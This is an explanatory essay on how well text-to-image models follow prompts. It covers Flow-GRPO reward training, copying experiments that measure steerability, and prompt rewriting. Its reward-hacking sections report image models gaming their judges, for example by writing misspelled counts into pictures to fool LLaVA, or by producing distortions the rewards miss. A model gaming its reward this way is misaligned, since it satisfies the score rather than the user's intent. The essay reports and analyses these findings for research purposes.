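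*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* reports in its supplement how well FLUX.1-dev's pictures matched the full prompts, as scored by GPT-4o. The model scored 93.5 out of 100 on simple prompts but only 57.2 on 40 contradictory ones. Switching prompts raised the contradictory score to 66.2 and barely lowered the simple one, to 93.1. On 100 prompts picked for their difficulty, it raised the score from 44.3 to 62.1. The gain on the 40 contradictory prompts is probably the better guide, because people chose them for being contradictory and not because models had failed on them.

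The method changes neither the model's weights nor the final prompt, so FLUX.1-dev could already produce many of these pictures. In Vafa and colleagues' terms, the problem was steerability. A third of the remaining failures seem to be pictures the model can't produce, such as an empty swimming pool or a compass marked north, south, south and west. In most of the others, the language model had picked a bad substitute, and correcting it by hand often fixed the picture.

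Newer models handle strange requests better than FLUX.1-dev, which dates from 2024, but they still often fail. GenOlympiad includes prompts that go against common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it came last. Nano Banana Pro passed 27.8% of these prompts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 38.4% by writing code.

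## Does training a model on an adherence score make it follow prompts better?

Developers can also use an adherence score to train the model. The model makes several pictures for a prompt, a judge model scores each one, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring pictures more likely. This is reinforcement learning with the score as the reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) described an early version in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They had a vision-language model describe each picture and rewarded the image model when the description resembled the prompt, so nobody had to rate pictures by hand.

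### From scores to new weights

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training, compares each picture only with others made from the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow-matching image models. Suppose the prompt asks for four bicycles, and the model makes a group of four pictures that show four, five, three and six of them. For counting prompts, the reward is

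r = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

The four pictures therefore get 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Each picture's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean (0.75), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.177):

A = 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41

Training then makes the sampling steps that produced the first picture more likely and those that produced the last one less likely, and does not adjust the steps for the other two. If all four pictures had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from the group.

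A limit keeps each update small. Let ρ be a step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The step contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a good step earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely, until the model makes a fresh batch of pictures.

GRPO needs a sampler with some randomness, and flow models normally use a deterministic one, so Liu and colleagues add noise at every step, with a correction that preserves the overall distribution of pictures. Each step is then a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability is easy to compute. They use 24 pictures per group, and only 10 sampling steps during training instead of the usual 40. The 10-step pictures are visibly worse, but training only requires comparing the pictures within a group.

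The last ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training maximises

average reward − β × D(trained model ‖ original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each sampling step, D is the squared distance between the two models' predictions of the next image, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the known exact solution to this kind of problem:

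p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the original model's distribution for the prompt, R is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula closely resembles the sharpened target of classifier-free guidance. If R is the logarithm of the judge's probability for "Yes, this matches", the solution is proportional to p₀ times that probability raised to the power 1/β. The judge replaces the implied classifier, and a small β acts like strong guidance that the user can't reduce.

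### What Flow-GRPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts built from GenEval's templates, with rewards from GenEval's own object detector. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, with counting rising from 0.50 to 0.95 and position from 0.24 to 0.99. In a separate run with a reward for spelling, the accuracy of text in its images rose from 59% to 92%.

To see whether anything else had got worse, they generated pictures for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, and scored them with measures not used in training. DeQA measures visible distortion. PickScore, like ImageReward, predicts which pictures people prefer.

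| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Trained without the penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |

The two trained models have the same GenEval score, but only the one trained with the penalty still makes good pictures. The penalty slowed training, but Liu and colleagues found that stopping the unpenalised run early did not give the same result.

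The penalty also preserved diversity. Without it, training on PickScore still gave high quality scores, but the pictures converged on one style and different seeds gave nearly identical results. None of the measures in the table would detect this, since each scores one picture at a time.

Some evidence suggests that the model did learn to follow prompts better. It was trained on 60 kinds of object, but its GenEval score on 20 others also rose, from 0.64 to 0.90. After training with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relationships, its score for two-dimensional position rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its score for number from 0.593 to 0.675. Colour improved slightly and texture got slightly worse.

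But 0.95 probably overstates how well the model follows prompts. The GenEval audit showed that the detector rejects many correct pictures from strong generators, so a model whose pictures pass 95% of the time has probably learned both to draw what the prompt asks for and to draw it in a way the detector recognises. The second skill is harmless if it only means drawing clear, well-separated objects, but it isn't better adherence.

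### Optimising a proxy

The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. He et al. call a proxy hackable if a model that maximises it can end up further from what the developer wants than it was before training. Researchers call this outcome reward hacking.

The formula for p* shows how a good judge can still be hackable. Suppose correct pictures get a reward of 0.9, because the judge is never quite sure. For every thousand of them, the original model makes one wrong picture that happens to get 1.0. After training, the ratio of such wrong pictures to correct ones is

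0.001 × exp(0.1/β)

At β = 0.05 there are about seven wrong pictures per thousand correct ones, too few to matter much. At β = 0.01 there are 22 wrong pictures for every correct one. The judge is the same in both cases, and it would do very well on a test of how often it agrees with people about ordinary pictures. Training favors the pictures with the highest rewards, however rare they were at first, so the judge's mistakes on those pictures matter far more than its average accuracy.

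Black and colleagues trained a model on prompts for a given number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The model learned to write something like the number into the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and LLaVA took the words as evidence of six turtles. At the time, Black and colleagues knew of no general remedy for this problem.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared rewards on Janus-Pro, a model that generates images token by token. They trained separate copies on an object detector, on a language model that judges the match with the prompt, and on HPS, a predictor of human preference. Training on each reward raised its own score but lowered others. The detector and the language-model judge led to simpler scenes with centred objects and lower aesthetic scores. HPS led to garish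 colours and less accurate compositions. None of the rewards consistently raised VQAScore, a measure of prompt adherence that was not used in training.

Training on each of the rewards produced pictures with distortions such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, one clean and one with such distortions. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and the language-model judge did so in 149. HPS scored the clean picture higher in only 53% of pairs. A model is barely penalized for these distortions if its reward doesn't detect them.

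Training still helped the smaller Janus-Pro on a separate benchmark, WISE, where GPT-4o rated it higher on prompt consistency, realism and looks after training with each reward. The larger version gained much less from the two adherence rewards (0.434 to about 0.44 for consistency), and training with HPS lowered its consistency to 0.416 and its realism from 0.547 to 0.475. Even a crude reward apparently helps a weak model, because the model has real mistakes to correct. In a better model, less of any further increase in reward comes from real improvement.

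A preference reward can also override a prompt's style instructions. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows an oily, over-rendered picture generated from a prompt that asked for minimalism. A person gave the picture a low score, but the reward model, which is biased towards that look, gave it a high one. In August 2026, *PAST* described reward hacking in image models as unresolved and listed distorted structure, lost detail and uniform patterns among its effects.

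### Stronger judges and mixed rewards

These judges may have been poor or too narrow. There is good evidence, up to a point, that better judges, or several used together, would leave the model less to exploit.

Hong and colleagues built a reward to detect unrealistic artefacts, which their existing rewards had missed. It uses a vision-language model to check a picture for them, with instructions tuned on about 200 labelled examples, and it scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the larger model's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the level before training. Consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the original 0.434.

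He and colleagues use disagreement between judges to detect possible reward hacking. For each picture, they compute the share of the batch that it beats under the training reward, and subtract the average share that it beats under two other reward models. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on spelling but only 20% on the other two scores 0.7, which suggests that its reward comes from a quirk of the spelling judge. They apply the drift penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest scores. They argue that penalising every picture slows learning and keeps the model close to what the original could already do. They report that the selective penalty is enough to prevent reward hacking. However, this method can't catch an error that all three judges share, and judges trained on similar human preferences may well share some.

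Ban and colleagues ran the most useful test of mixed rewards, training two models on 10,000 other prompts from the arena behind their benchmark. Their adherence reward is the same kind of checklist, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone, the HPSv3 score rose by 33% but the checklist score fell by about 14%, even though HPSv3's preference data covers fit to the prompt as well as looks. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 8% without improving either preference score.

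Adding the two kinds of reward directly works badly if one varies much more than the other within a group, because the more variable reward then determines nearly every comparison. Ban and colleagues instead compute the advantage separately for each reward and add the advantages. On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist and PickScore this way raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

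They then tested the trained models on Arena-T2I Hard and DPG-Bench. The figures are shares of checklist questions passed.

| Training reward | SD 3.5 Medium, Arena-T2I Hard | SD 3.5 Medium, DPG-Bench | FLUX.1-dev, Arena-T2I Hard | FLUX.1-dev, DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 0.894 | 0.446 | 0.902 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 0.894 | 0.463 | 0.919 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.875 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
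| ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.894 | 0.425 | 0.910 |
| Four preference rewards | 0.322 | 0.887 | 0.461 | 0.906 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.915 | 0.529 | 0.935 |

The number of rewards evidently matters less than what they measure. Training Stable Diffusion on a mix of four preference models left it slightly worse than before, probably because all four tend to give high scores to the same kind of attractive picture. A checklist and a preference model make different mistakes, so a picture that one overrates is less likely to score well on the other.

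The combination seems to improve adherence, not just exploit the errors of the scoring model used in training, because a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the results. People also preferred the combination, though less strongly. In 1,899 votes on the Stable Diffusion version, they chose it 64.1% of the time across all its rivals, but only 55.9% of the time over the untrained model. Even after training, FLUX.1-dev remains far behind the best commercial systems.

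Details of the reward also mattered. Ban and colleagues' checklist normally gives a picture no credit for an object's attributes, such as the colour of a hat, if the object is missing. When they removed this rule, the resulting model won only 45.8% of comparisons with the standard one.

The choice of judge probably matters at least as much. Ban and colleagues checked three candidate judges against a person's answers to 1,810 questions. Qwen3-VL-32B caught only 49% of the failures, so a model trained on its judgments could earn the reward for about half of the details it left out. The two better judges caught 81% to 85%, so a model trained on theirs could still earn it for roughly one missing detail in six.

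Developers can also reward diversity directly. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) adds a bonus for varied pictures. The diversity score is a proxy, like the adherence score, and the paper warns that a model may over-exploit the bonus at the expense of the main task.

### Habits picked up from a critic

A single score doesn't identify which part of the prompt a model got wrong. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies training that uses written criticism instead. When an image model draws three monkeys for "four brown monkeys", a critic model rewrites the prompt to stress the number. A copy of the image model, the teacher, receives the rewritten prompt. The image model itself, the student, receives the original prompt and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

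The original prompt already said "four", so correcting only the faulty phrase would change nothing. The critic has to write something longer, and in the monkey example it added a mossy log and golden sunset light. It typically expanded 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of its versions contained a setting or lighting that nobody had requested. The student then learns to put the monkeys on a log at sunset when the prompt asks only for "four brown monkeys".

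Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect by telling the critic to put sunset light into every rewrite. Its verdicts on the pictures stayed almost the same. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the share of test pictures with sunset light rose from 2.2% to 82.1%, while the GenEval 2 score changed only from 19.6 to 19.4. A second method, which also pushes the student away from a description of the faulty picture, raised the share to 99.6%. Across tests of sunset light, cold light and a vintage-film look on three image models, the inserted style appeared in 52% to 99.9% of pictures. These were deliberate stress tests, but training with an ordinary critic also reduced the share of plain backgrounds on Stable Diffusion from 62.2% to about 49% with both methods.

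The adherence score can even rise while this happens. On FLUX.2 Klein with the vintage-film critic, the second method raised the GenEval 2 score from 23.5 to 28.5 and the share of pictures that looked like old photographs from 3.8% to 94.2%. The checklist covers only what is in the prompt, and the prompt doesn't mention film, so the vintage look doesn't lower the score. A more accurate judge wouldn't change this. The higher-scoring model would be worse for the race organiser, who never thought to write "not a vintage photograph".

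The remedy that Li and colleagues propose, Hindsight Twins, has the critic write its description with a gap in it. The program fills the gap once with the correction ("four brown monkeys") and once with the mistake ("three brown monkeys"), and trains the student towards

v(c) + λw [v(correction) − v(mistake)]

where v is the teacher's prediction for a prompt, c is the user's own prompt, λ sets the strength, and w gives more weight to high noise, when the layout forms. The log and the sunset appear in both versions and mostly cancel, just as features shared by a prompt and a negative prompt cancel in guidance.

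With the sunset critic, this kept sunset light at 2.4% on Stable Diffusion and raised the GenEval 2 score to 30.2. With the ordinary critic, held-out scores rose from 33.9 to 45.3 on Qwen-Image-2512 and from 19.6 to 30.7 on Stable Diffusion, but only from 23.5 to 25.4 on FLUX.2 Klein. A judge from a different model family confirmed all three gains. Reinforcement learning on the share of passed questions produced almost no gain under the same conditions, but it learned from only one picture per prompt, while Flow-GRPO used 24. The habit measurements don't cover that reward-trained model, so they show which habits written criticism can pass on, but not what training on a score alone does.

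Hindsight Twins also changed parts of the picture that the prompt didn't specify. With the ordinary critic, the share of plain backgrounds on Stable Diffusion rose from 62.2% to 76.2%, and to 82.9% after more training. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage of the method, because the critic's scenery stayed out of the pictures. But a user who types "four brown monkeys" hoping for a forest is less likely to get one than before the training.

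## Can people get the image they have in mind?

Adherence scores don't account for the user's goal, and the simplest way for researchers to know that goal is to assign it. In several experiments, people looked at a target picture and tried to reproduce it with an image generator.

### Two ways to fall short

Vafa and colleagues start with a reward r(x), which measures how well a picture x suits a particular person, like U(x) in the first section. Let S be the set of pictures that a model can produce, and let h be the picture the person ends up with. Write r*(all) for the reward of the best possible picture and r*(S) for the reward of the best one in the model's range. The person's shortfall then splits in two:

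r*(all) − r(h) = [r*(all) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap, what the person loses because the model can't make the ideal picture. The second is the steerability gap, what they lose because they can't get the model to make the best picture it can.

Suppose the race organiser would give her ideal poster 10 points, the best poster the model could make 9, and the one she gets after an hour of typing 5. She loses 1 point to producibility and 4 to steerability. Better training data might recover the first point, but she needs a better way of controlling the model to recover the other four. Neither gap means much alone. A model that always returned the same picture of a teapot would have no steerability gap, because that picture would also be the best it could make.

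Normally nobody can calculate these gaps, because r is in the user's head and S is too large to search. Vafa and colleagues get around this by asking a person to use the model to reproduce a picture it has already made, x_g. The reward becomes −d(x_g, x), where d is how different the two pictures look to other people. The best possible reward is zero, and the model can reach it because it made x_g, so the producibility gap is zero and all of d(x_g, h) is the steerability gap. If the target were an ordinary photograph, a bad copy might only mean that the model can't make such a picture.

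The steerability gap reflects chance and the limits of language as well as any lack of skill. It compares the person's result with the best single picture the model can produce, but a prompt only selects a distribution of pictures. Even someone who guessed the exact caption behind x_g would get a different picture from a new seed.

### Copying a model's own pictures

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on ten image models released between 2022 and 2024: DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, two of FLUX, Ideogram 2 and Photon Flash. They made each goal picture from a random caption in a dataset. Participants saw the picture but not the caption, and had five attempts to reproduce it, seeing each result before writing the next prompt. The 277 participants worked on 554 goals and produced 2,770 pictures. Other people then rated the results with the goal in front of them,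 so they could compare each picture with the intent, whereas raters usually have only the prompt.

The raters said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the results, and very dissatisfied with 27%. They said they would be very satisfied with only 10%. Photon Flash did best and DALL-E 2 worst, but the differences were small. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

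Revising the prompt helped only modestly. After four rounds of revision, the fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if revision had no effect. The rate ranged from 51% for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74% for Photon Flash.

Raters also saw each prompt beside two pictures, the goal and the model's attempt, and chose the picture that the prompt described better. They chose the goal 54% of the time for first attempts and 62% for fifth attempts. Vafa and colleagues take this as evidence that the models fail to draw what people describe. The 54% is weak evidence, because a prompt like "a dog on a beach" can fit both pictures equally well when the model follows it, and raters would then choose the goal about half the time. The 62% is stronger evidence, because by the fifth attempt people had stated details of the goal that the model then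 left out.

The 60% failure rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary users. Copying is harder in one way, because the copyist has to match one particular picture, while the organiser would be happy with many different posters. But it is easier in other ways. The researcher supplies the target and it stays on the screen, so the copyist doesn't have to imagine anything or decide what they want. Wen and colleagues let people choose their own goals, such as a picture of their ideal room, and asked separately whether the system had helped them work out what they wanted. The copying targets also came from ordinary captions, so they were the kind of picture the model readily makes. Someone who wants a rare picture would probably have a harder time. The copying study is good evidence that a large steerability gap exists, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is in everyday use.

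### Learning or luck

The best of a person's five attempts will usually be better than their first, even if they learn nothing along the way. Vafa and colleagues used DreamSim, a measure that imitates human judgments of how similar two images look, to estimate how much of the improvement came from having more tries. On average, a person's best attempt scored 23% higher than their first.

They then had GPT-4o write more detailed variations of the first prompts from 100 attempts, without showing it the goal or any results. GPT-4o achieved 52% of the human improvement with as many rewrites as the people had, and 87% with 20 rewrites.

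The program rewrote prompts blindly, but it was instructed to add detail, which tends to help with models trained on long captions. Each rewrite also came with fresh noise, so some of the gain would have appeared if people had rerun the same prompt. Still, a program that couldn't see anything achieved half the gain that people got by looking at their results and thinking about them. Someone who knows the goal would still have to pick the best of its pictures.

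An earlier copying game, *ArtWhisperer* (2023), collected more than 50,000 interactions with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and defined steerability as the expected number of tries a person needs. If every try succeeds independently with probability q, that number is 1/q. In the newer study, 40% of results satisfied raters, which would mean two and a half tries. But tries aren't independent, because a goal that is hard to put into words on the first attempt is usually still hard on the fourth. Some people would therefore succeed on the first try, while others never would.

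Seeds are another source of luck. Letting participants choose the seed as well as the prompt made no significant difference, which is unsurprising, since a seed number gives no hint of what the picture will look like. When Vafa and colleagues limited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to a few seeds, and in the extreme case to the single seed that had produced the goal, people's copies came closer to the goals, but the model's range shrank. The researchers estimated that the restricted model could not approach pictures from other companies' models as closely as the unrestricted one could.

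Classifier-free guidance also narrows what a model produces, so strong guidance may well make this copying test easier for the same reason. This is a prediction from the seed experiment and was not tested in the study. If it's right, a developer could raise a steerability score by making every picture look alike. But a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to steer, since DALL-E 3 was no harder to steer than the less capable DALL-E 2.

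### The same test with headlines

Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. A participant saw the original headline and the rewritten one, which was the goal, and had five attempts to make the model turn the original into the goal. Participants could not use words that appeared in the goal but not in the original, which kept them from dictating the answer. The experiment had 62 participants and 118 goals.

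Raters were very satisfied with only about 17% of the results. In 47% of cases, with a standard error of 3 points, the last headline was closer to the goal than the first, so revising the prompt did not measurably improve the results. This rate was highest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59%) and lowest for GPT-4o (40%), but each model's standard error was about 6 points, so the differences may be due to chance.

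The ban on words makes this a strange task, because someone who knows exactly which headline they want would type it rather than use a language model. The result is more relevant to people who can recognise the tone they want but not name it. It shows that the difficulty isn't limited to pictures, though headlines are very short and these models are old.

### What a better model adds

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better model helps people get closer to a target image, and how much of the gain depends on their own prompts. The December 2023 experiment had 1,893 participants after exclusions. Each had 25 minutes and at least ten tries to replicate one of 15 stock images, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of $4. Participants were randomly assigned DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4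 silently rewriting their prompts, and didn't know which they had. The researchers ran every prompt ten times and averaged the CLIP similarity between the results and the target, so that one lucky image wouldn't inflate a prompt's score.

People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the words in both groups' prompts, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

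Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to test whether the model or the prompts caused the improvement. The table shows the gain in similarity relative to DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

| Prompts written by | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produces 51% of the total gain. Jahani and colleagues attribute the remaining 49% to people changing their prompts to suit the new model.

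This split depends on which change comes first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 on the old model, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The new model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Neither order is more correct, so a three-part split is more informative. The new model alone brings 51% of the gain, the new prompts alone bring 12%, and the remaining 37% appears only when people have both, because the old model can't carry out the longer descriptions.

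The prompts' share is also a rough estimate, because it comes from comparing different people, while the model's share comes from comparing results for the same prompts. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval of about 0.001 to 0.015 for the gain from changed prompts, so their true share could be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 100%.

All of these effects are small. People do adapt to a better model, but half of 0.19 standard deviations is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their copies get only slightly closer to the target. This is compatible with the modest improvement Vafa and colleagues found, though the two experiments don't measure quite the same thing. The stock images came from photographers and designers, so some of the remaining distance is a producibility gap.

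CLIP is a crude judge of arrangement here too, but Jahani and colleagues repeated their analysis with DreamSim and got consistent results.

### When rewriting helps and when it hurts

The third group in the December 2023 experiment did worse than the people whose prompts went through mostly unchanged. GPT-4's hidden rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% interval 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The true loss may be larger, because GPT-4 sometimes changed the comparison group's prompts too, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

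This result is compatible with the success of blind rewriting because the two experiments treat bad rewrites differently. Vafa and colleagues counted only the best of several pictures, so a bad rewrite did not lower the result. Jahani and colleagues averaged over every picture, and their participants could neither see nor refuse the new wording. Offering people several rewrites to choose from should therefore help, even when imposing one of those rewrites on them makes their results worse.

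Rewriting should also look worst when the task is copying, because added details do the most harm to someone who has a particular picture in mind, as with the two backpacks.

### Does prompting skill still matter?

Jahani and colleagues also had a theory about who benefits from better models. Let θ be the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompts. They assume that the quality of the result is

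Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

If each unit of effort costs k, a person who stops when more effort isn't worthwhile reaches

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

With k = 0.1 and a model at θ = 0.5, a skilled user (s = 1) reaches 0.80 and a novice (s = 0.4) reaches 0.50. With a better model at θ = 0.8, they reach 0.88 and 0.69, so the difference between them falls from 0.30 to 0.19. In the experiment, weaker performers gained more from DALL-E 3 than stronger ones did, as predicted.

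Newer evidence doesn't fit so well. *AtelierEval* (2026) had 24 novices and 24 skilled users write prompts for tasks of three kinds: open requests, lists of strict requirements, and target pictures to imitate. They wrote one prompt per task and saw no results. A judge model then checked the pictures against a list of features for each task, counting the best of four pictures. These are the percentages of features present, averaged over all three kinds of task:

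| Image model | Novices | Skilled users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 46.3 | 65.4 | 19.1 |
| FLUX.1 Pro | 56.8 | 73.1 | 16.3 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 66.4 | 83.5 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 58.2 | 84.9 | 26.7 |

The difference is largest with Gemini 3 Pro Image, the newest of the four, but each group had only 24 people, so this is weak evidence. Jahani and colleagues also defined skill differently, ranking people by how well they did in the experiment itself. Still, there is no sign here that better models have made skill unimportant. On the tasks with strict requirements, novices writing their own prompts for GPT-Image-1 scored 62.8%, lower than the 69.6% achieved by pasting in the task description word for word.

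The imitation tasks are the closest match to the older copying studies. *AtelierEval* checked the prompts and the pictures for the same features, which helps show where features were lost.

| Writer of the prompt | Features stated in the prompt | Present with GPT-Image-1 | Present with FLUX.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Skilled users | 71.3% | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.6% | 76.5% | 57.9% |
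| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

Novices left well over half of the features out of their prompts, and their pictures lacked about as many. With skilled users, FLUX.1 Pro's pictures had far fewer features than the prompts included, whereas GPT-Image-1's had almost as many. These figures understate how many of the included features went missing, because a picture can also contain features that its prompt doesn't mention. In the older study, models lost details that people had stated. With a better model, more of the loss seems to happen when people don't describe what matters in the picture they're looking at.

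This is an easier standard than the one in the older study by Vafa and colleagues, which had people compare whole pictures, because many different pictures can satisfy a list of features. So the higher scores don't prove that the steerability gap has shrunk by any particular amount.

The two language models in the table, which worked from structured instructions, were better than the skilled users at getting the target's features into the picture. Anyone who already has a picture like the one they want can therefore have a language model describe it. This helps the organiser if she has a photograph of last year's poster, but not if she has only imagined the image she wants.

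### Choosing pictures instead of describing them

People can often recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. Vafa and colleagues tested a method that takes advantage of this:

1. The user writes one prompt, and the model makes a picture.
2. The system makes small changes to the numbers behind that picture, meaning its starting noise and the encoded prompt, and shows the two pictures that result.
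3. The user picks one of them or keeps the current picture.
4. The system makes new variations of whichever picture the user chose, and so on for a fixed number of rounds.

In the simplest version, the changes are random. In a more advanced version, reinforcement learning sets their size based on the round and whether the user has just accepted a suggestion. Large changes are useful early on, and small ones when the user keeps refusing. During training, a program took the place of people and always chose the picture closest to the goal, as measured by DreamSim.

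Five hundred people then tried to reproduce pictures made by Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same number of attempts for each method. Some targets were ordinary pictures and others were geometric tile patterns, which are hard to put into words. The gain is the average rise in DreamSim similarity to the target from the first attempt to the last.

| Method | Ordinary pictures, last closer than first | Gain | Tile patterns, last closer than first | Gain |
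|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
| Choosing, random changes | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Choosing, learned changes | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

The average gain from learned changes was more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts. The advantage of random changes is less certain because the percentages have standard errors of roughly 3 to 5 points.

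The comparison favours choosing pictures over rewriting prompts. People who chose could keep a good picture when the new suggestions were worse, while people who rewrote their prompts had to accept the last result. Comparing the best picture from each method would have been fairer. DreamSim was also used both to train the method and to score the results, although real people made the choices. Stable Diffusion 1.4 follows text badly by current standards, so prompts would probably do better against this method on a newer model. I expect choosing to keep some of its advantage for things like tile patterns, which are hard to describe even to a model that follows text well.

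In later systems, people choose among pictures of things they imagine, which answers the objection that copying an image isn't creating one. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* describes one such system, MultiBO. In each round, the user picks which of several new pictures come closest to the one in their mind, and MultiBO uses those choices to make the next set. In tests with 30 users, the results were more satisfying than those of existing methods.

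Other systems offer a choice of wordings. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* presents an agent that suggests several expanded prompts in each round and adapts them to the user's earlier choices. Human raters found it significantly better than competing methods. *POET* (2025) looks for ways a model's pictures are alike and expands the prompt to make them more varied. In a study of open creative tasks, its 28 users needed fewer prompts to get a picture they were satisfied with. Both studies are small and were done by the systems' inventors, but they support the idea that rewriting prompts helps when the user can choose among the results.

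### Editing a picture in conversation

In both large copying experiments, every prompt started a new picture, so a participant who got the right dog on the wrong beach couldn't keep the dog. Many current services can edit an existing picture, which lets the user ask for a different beach, though the edit may also change the dog. Editing should make later attempts more useful than they were in 2023 and 2024.

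Some edits are still hard to ask for in words. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, had 30 designers and design students refine pictures in three ways: selecting a region and typing an instruction, drawing and writing on the picture with a pen, and combining the two. Participants rated the combination highest overall. The pen made spatial changes faster and less tiring, while text worked well for materials, styles and changes to the whole picture.

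Text was at a disadvantage in this comparison, because people selected regions with a mouse in the text condition and used a pen in the other. Park and colleagues chose this setup to match how commercial tools worked. The ratings also measure how the designers felt about the process, not how close they came to a known goal. But the pattern makes sense, because drawing an arrow is easier than writing a sentence when you want to move a bicycle a little to the left.

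*What to Edit Next* (2026) draws on 100,000 conversations about making images in Alibaba's Qwen app. In 80.1% of them, the text alone wasn't enough to suggest a useful next edit, because the suggestion depended on what was in the picture. A system that used the picture to suggest edits raised the rate at which users took an image away by 16.3% and the number of turns per user by 39.9%. More people apparently ended up with a picture worth keeping, but nobody asked them what they had wanted at the start. The longer conversations could mean either that they enjoyed exploring or that they needed more corrections.

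More rounds of editing don't always bring a picture closer to the goal. *EditRefiner* (2026) tested an automatic system that finds and corrects flaws in edited pictures. Most of the improvement came in the first one or two rounds. It levelled off by the third or fourth, and with further editing, errors built up and the subject drifted from its original appearance. The test involved no users, but a person who keeps asking for small corrections may well run into the same problem.

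When people edit an image, they also intend everything else to stay the same, though they hardly ever say so. This includes things that are temporarily hidden. If the organiser parks a van in front of her fence and then changes her mind, she expects the old fence to come back, not a new one. *Making Implicit Preservation Intent Explicit in Conversational Image Editing* (2026) points out that existing methods and tests concentrate on what is visible or on the final picture, and have mostly neglected hidden content. A model could therefore pass such tests even if it removed the van and put a hedge where the fence had been.

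## What decides the parts of an image that the prompt leaves open?

A model has to fill in every part of a picture, including the parts nobody described. The race organiser never mentioned a sky, but her poster will have one, and it has to be some colour. A model's default is whatever it produces for an aspect that the prompt leaves open. Because prompts carry so much less information than pictures, defaults determine most of what appears.

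### Three hundred bits against a million

A prompt contains far less information than an image. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each word of a prompt is a choice among about 1,000 plausible words, it carries about 10 bits, so a 30-word prompt carries about 300. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, compressed to one bit per pixel, takes about a million. By this estimate, the prompt supplies roughly one in every 3,500 of the image's bits.

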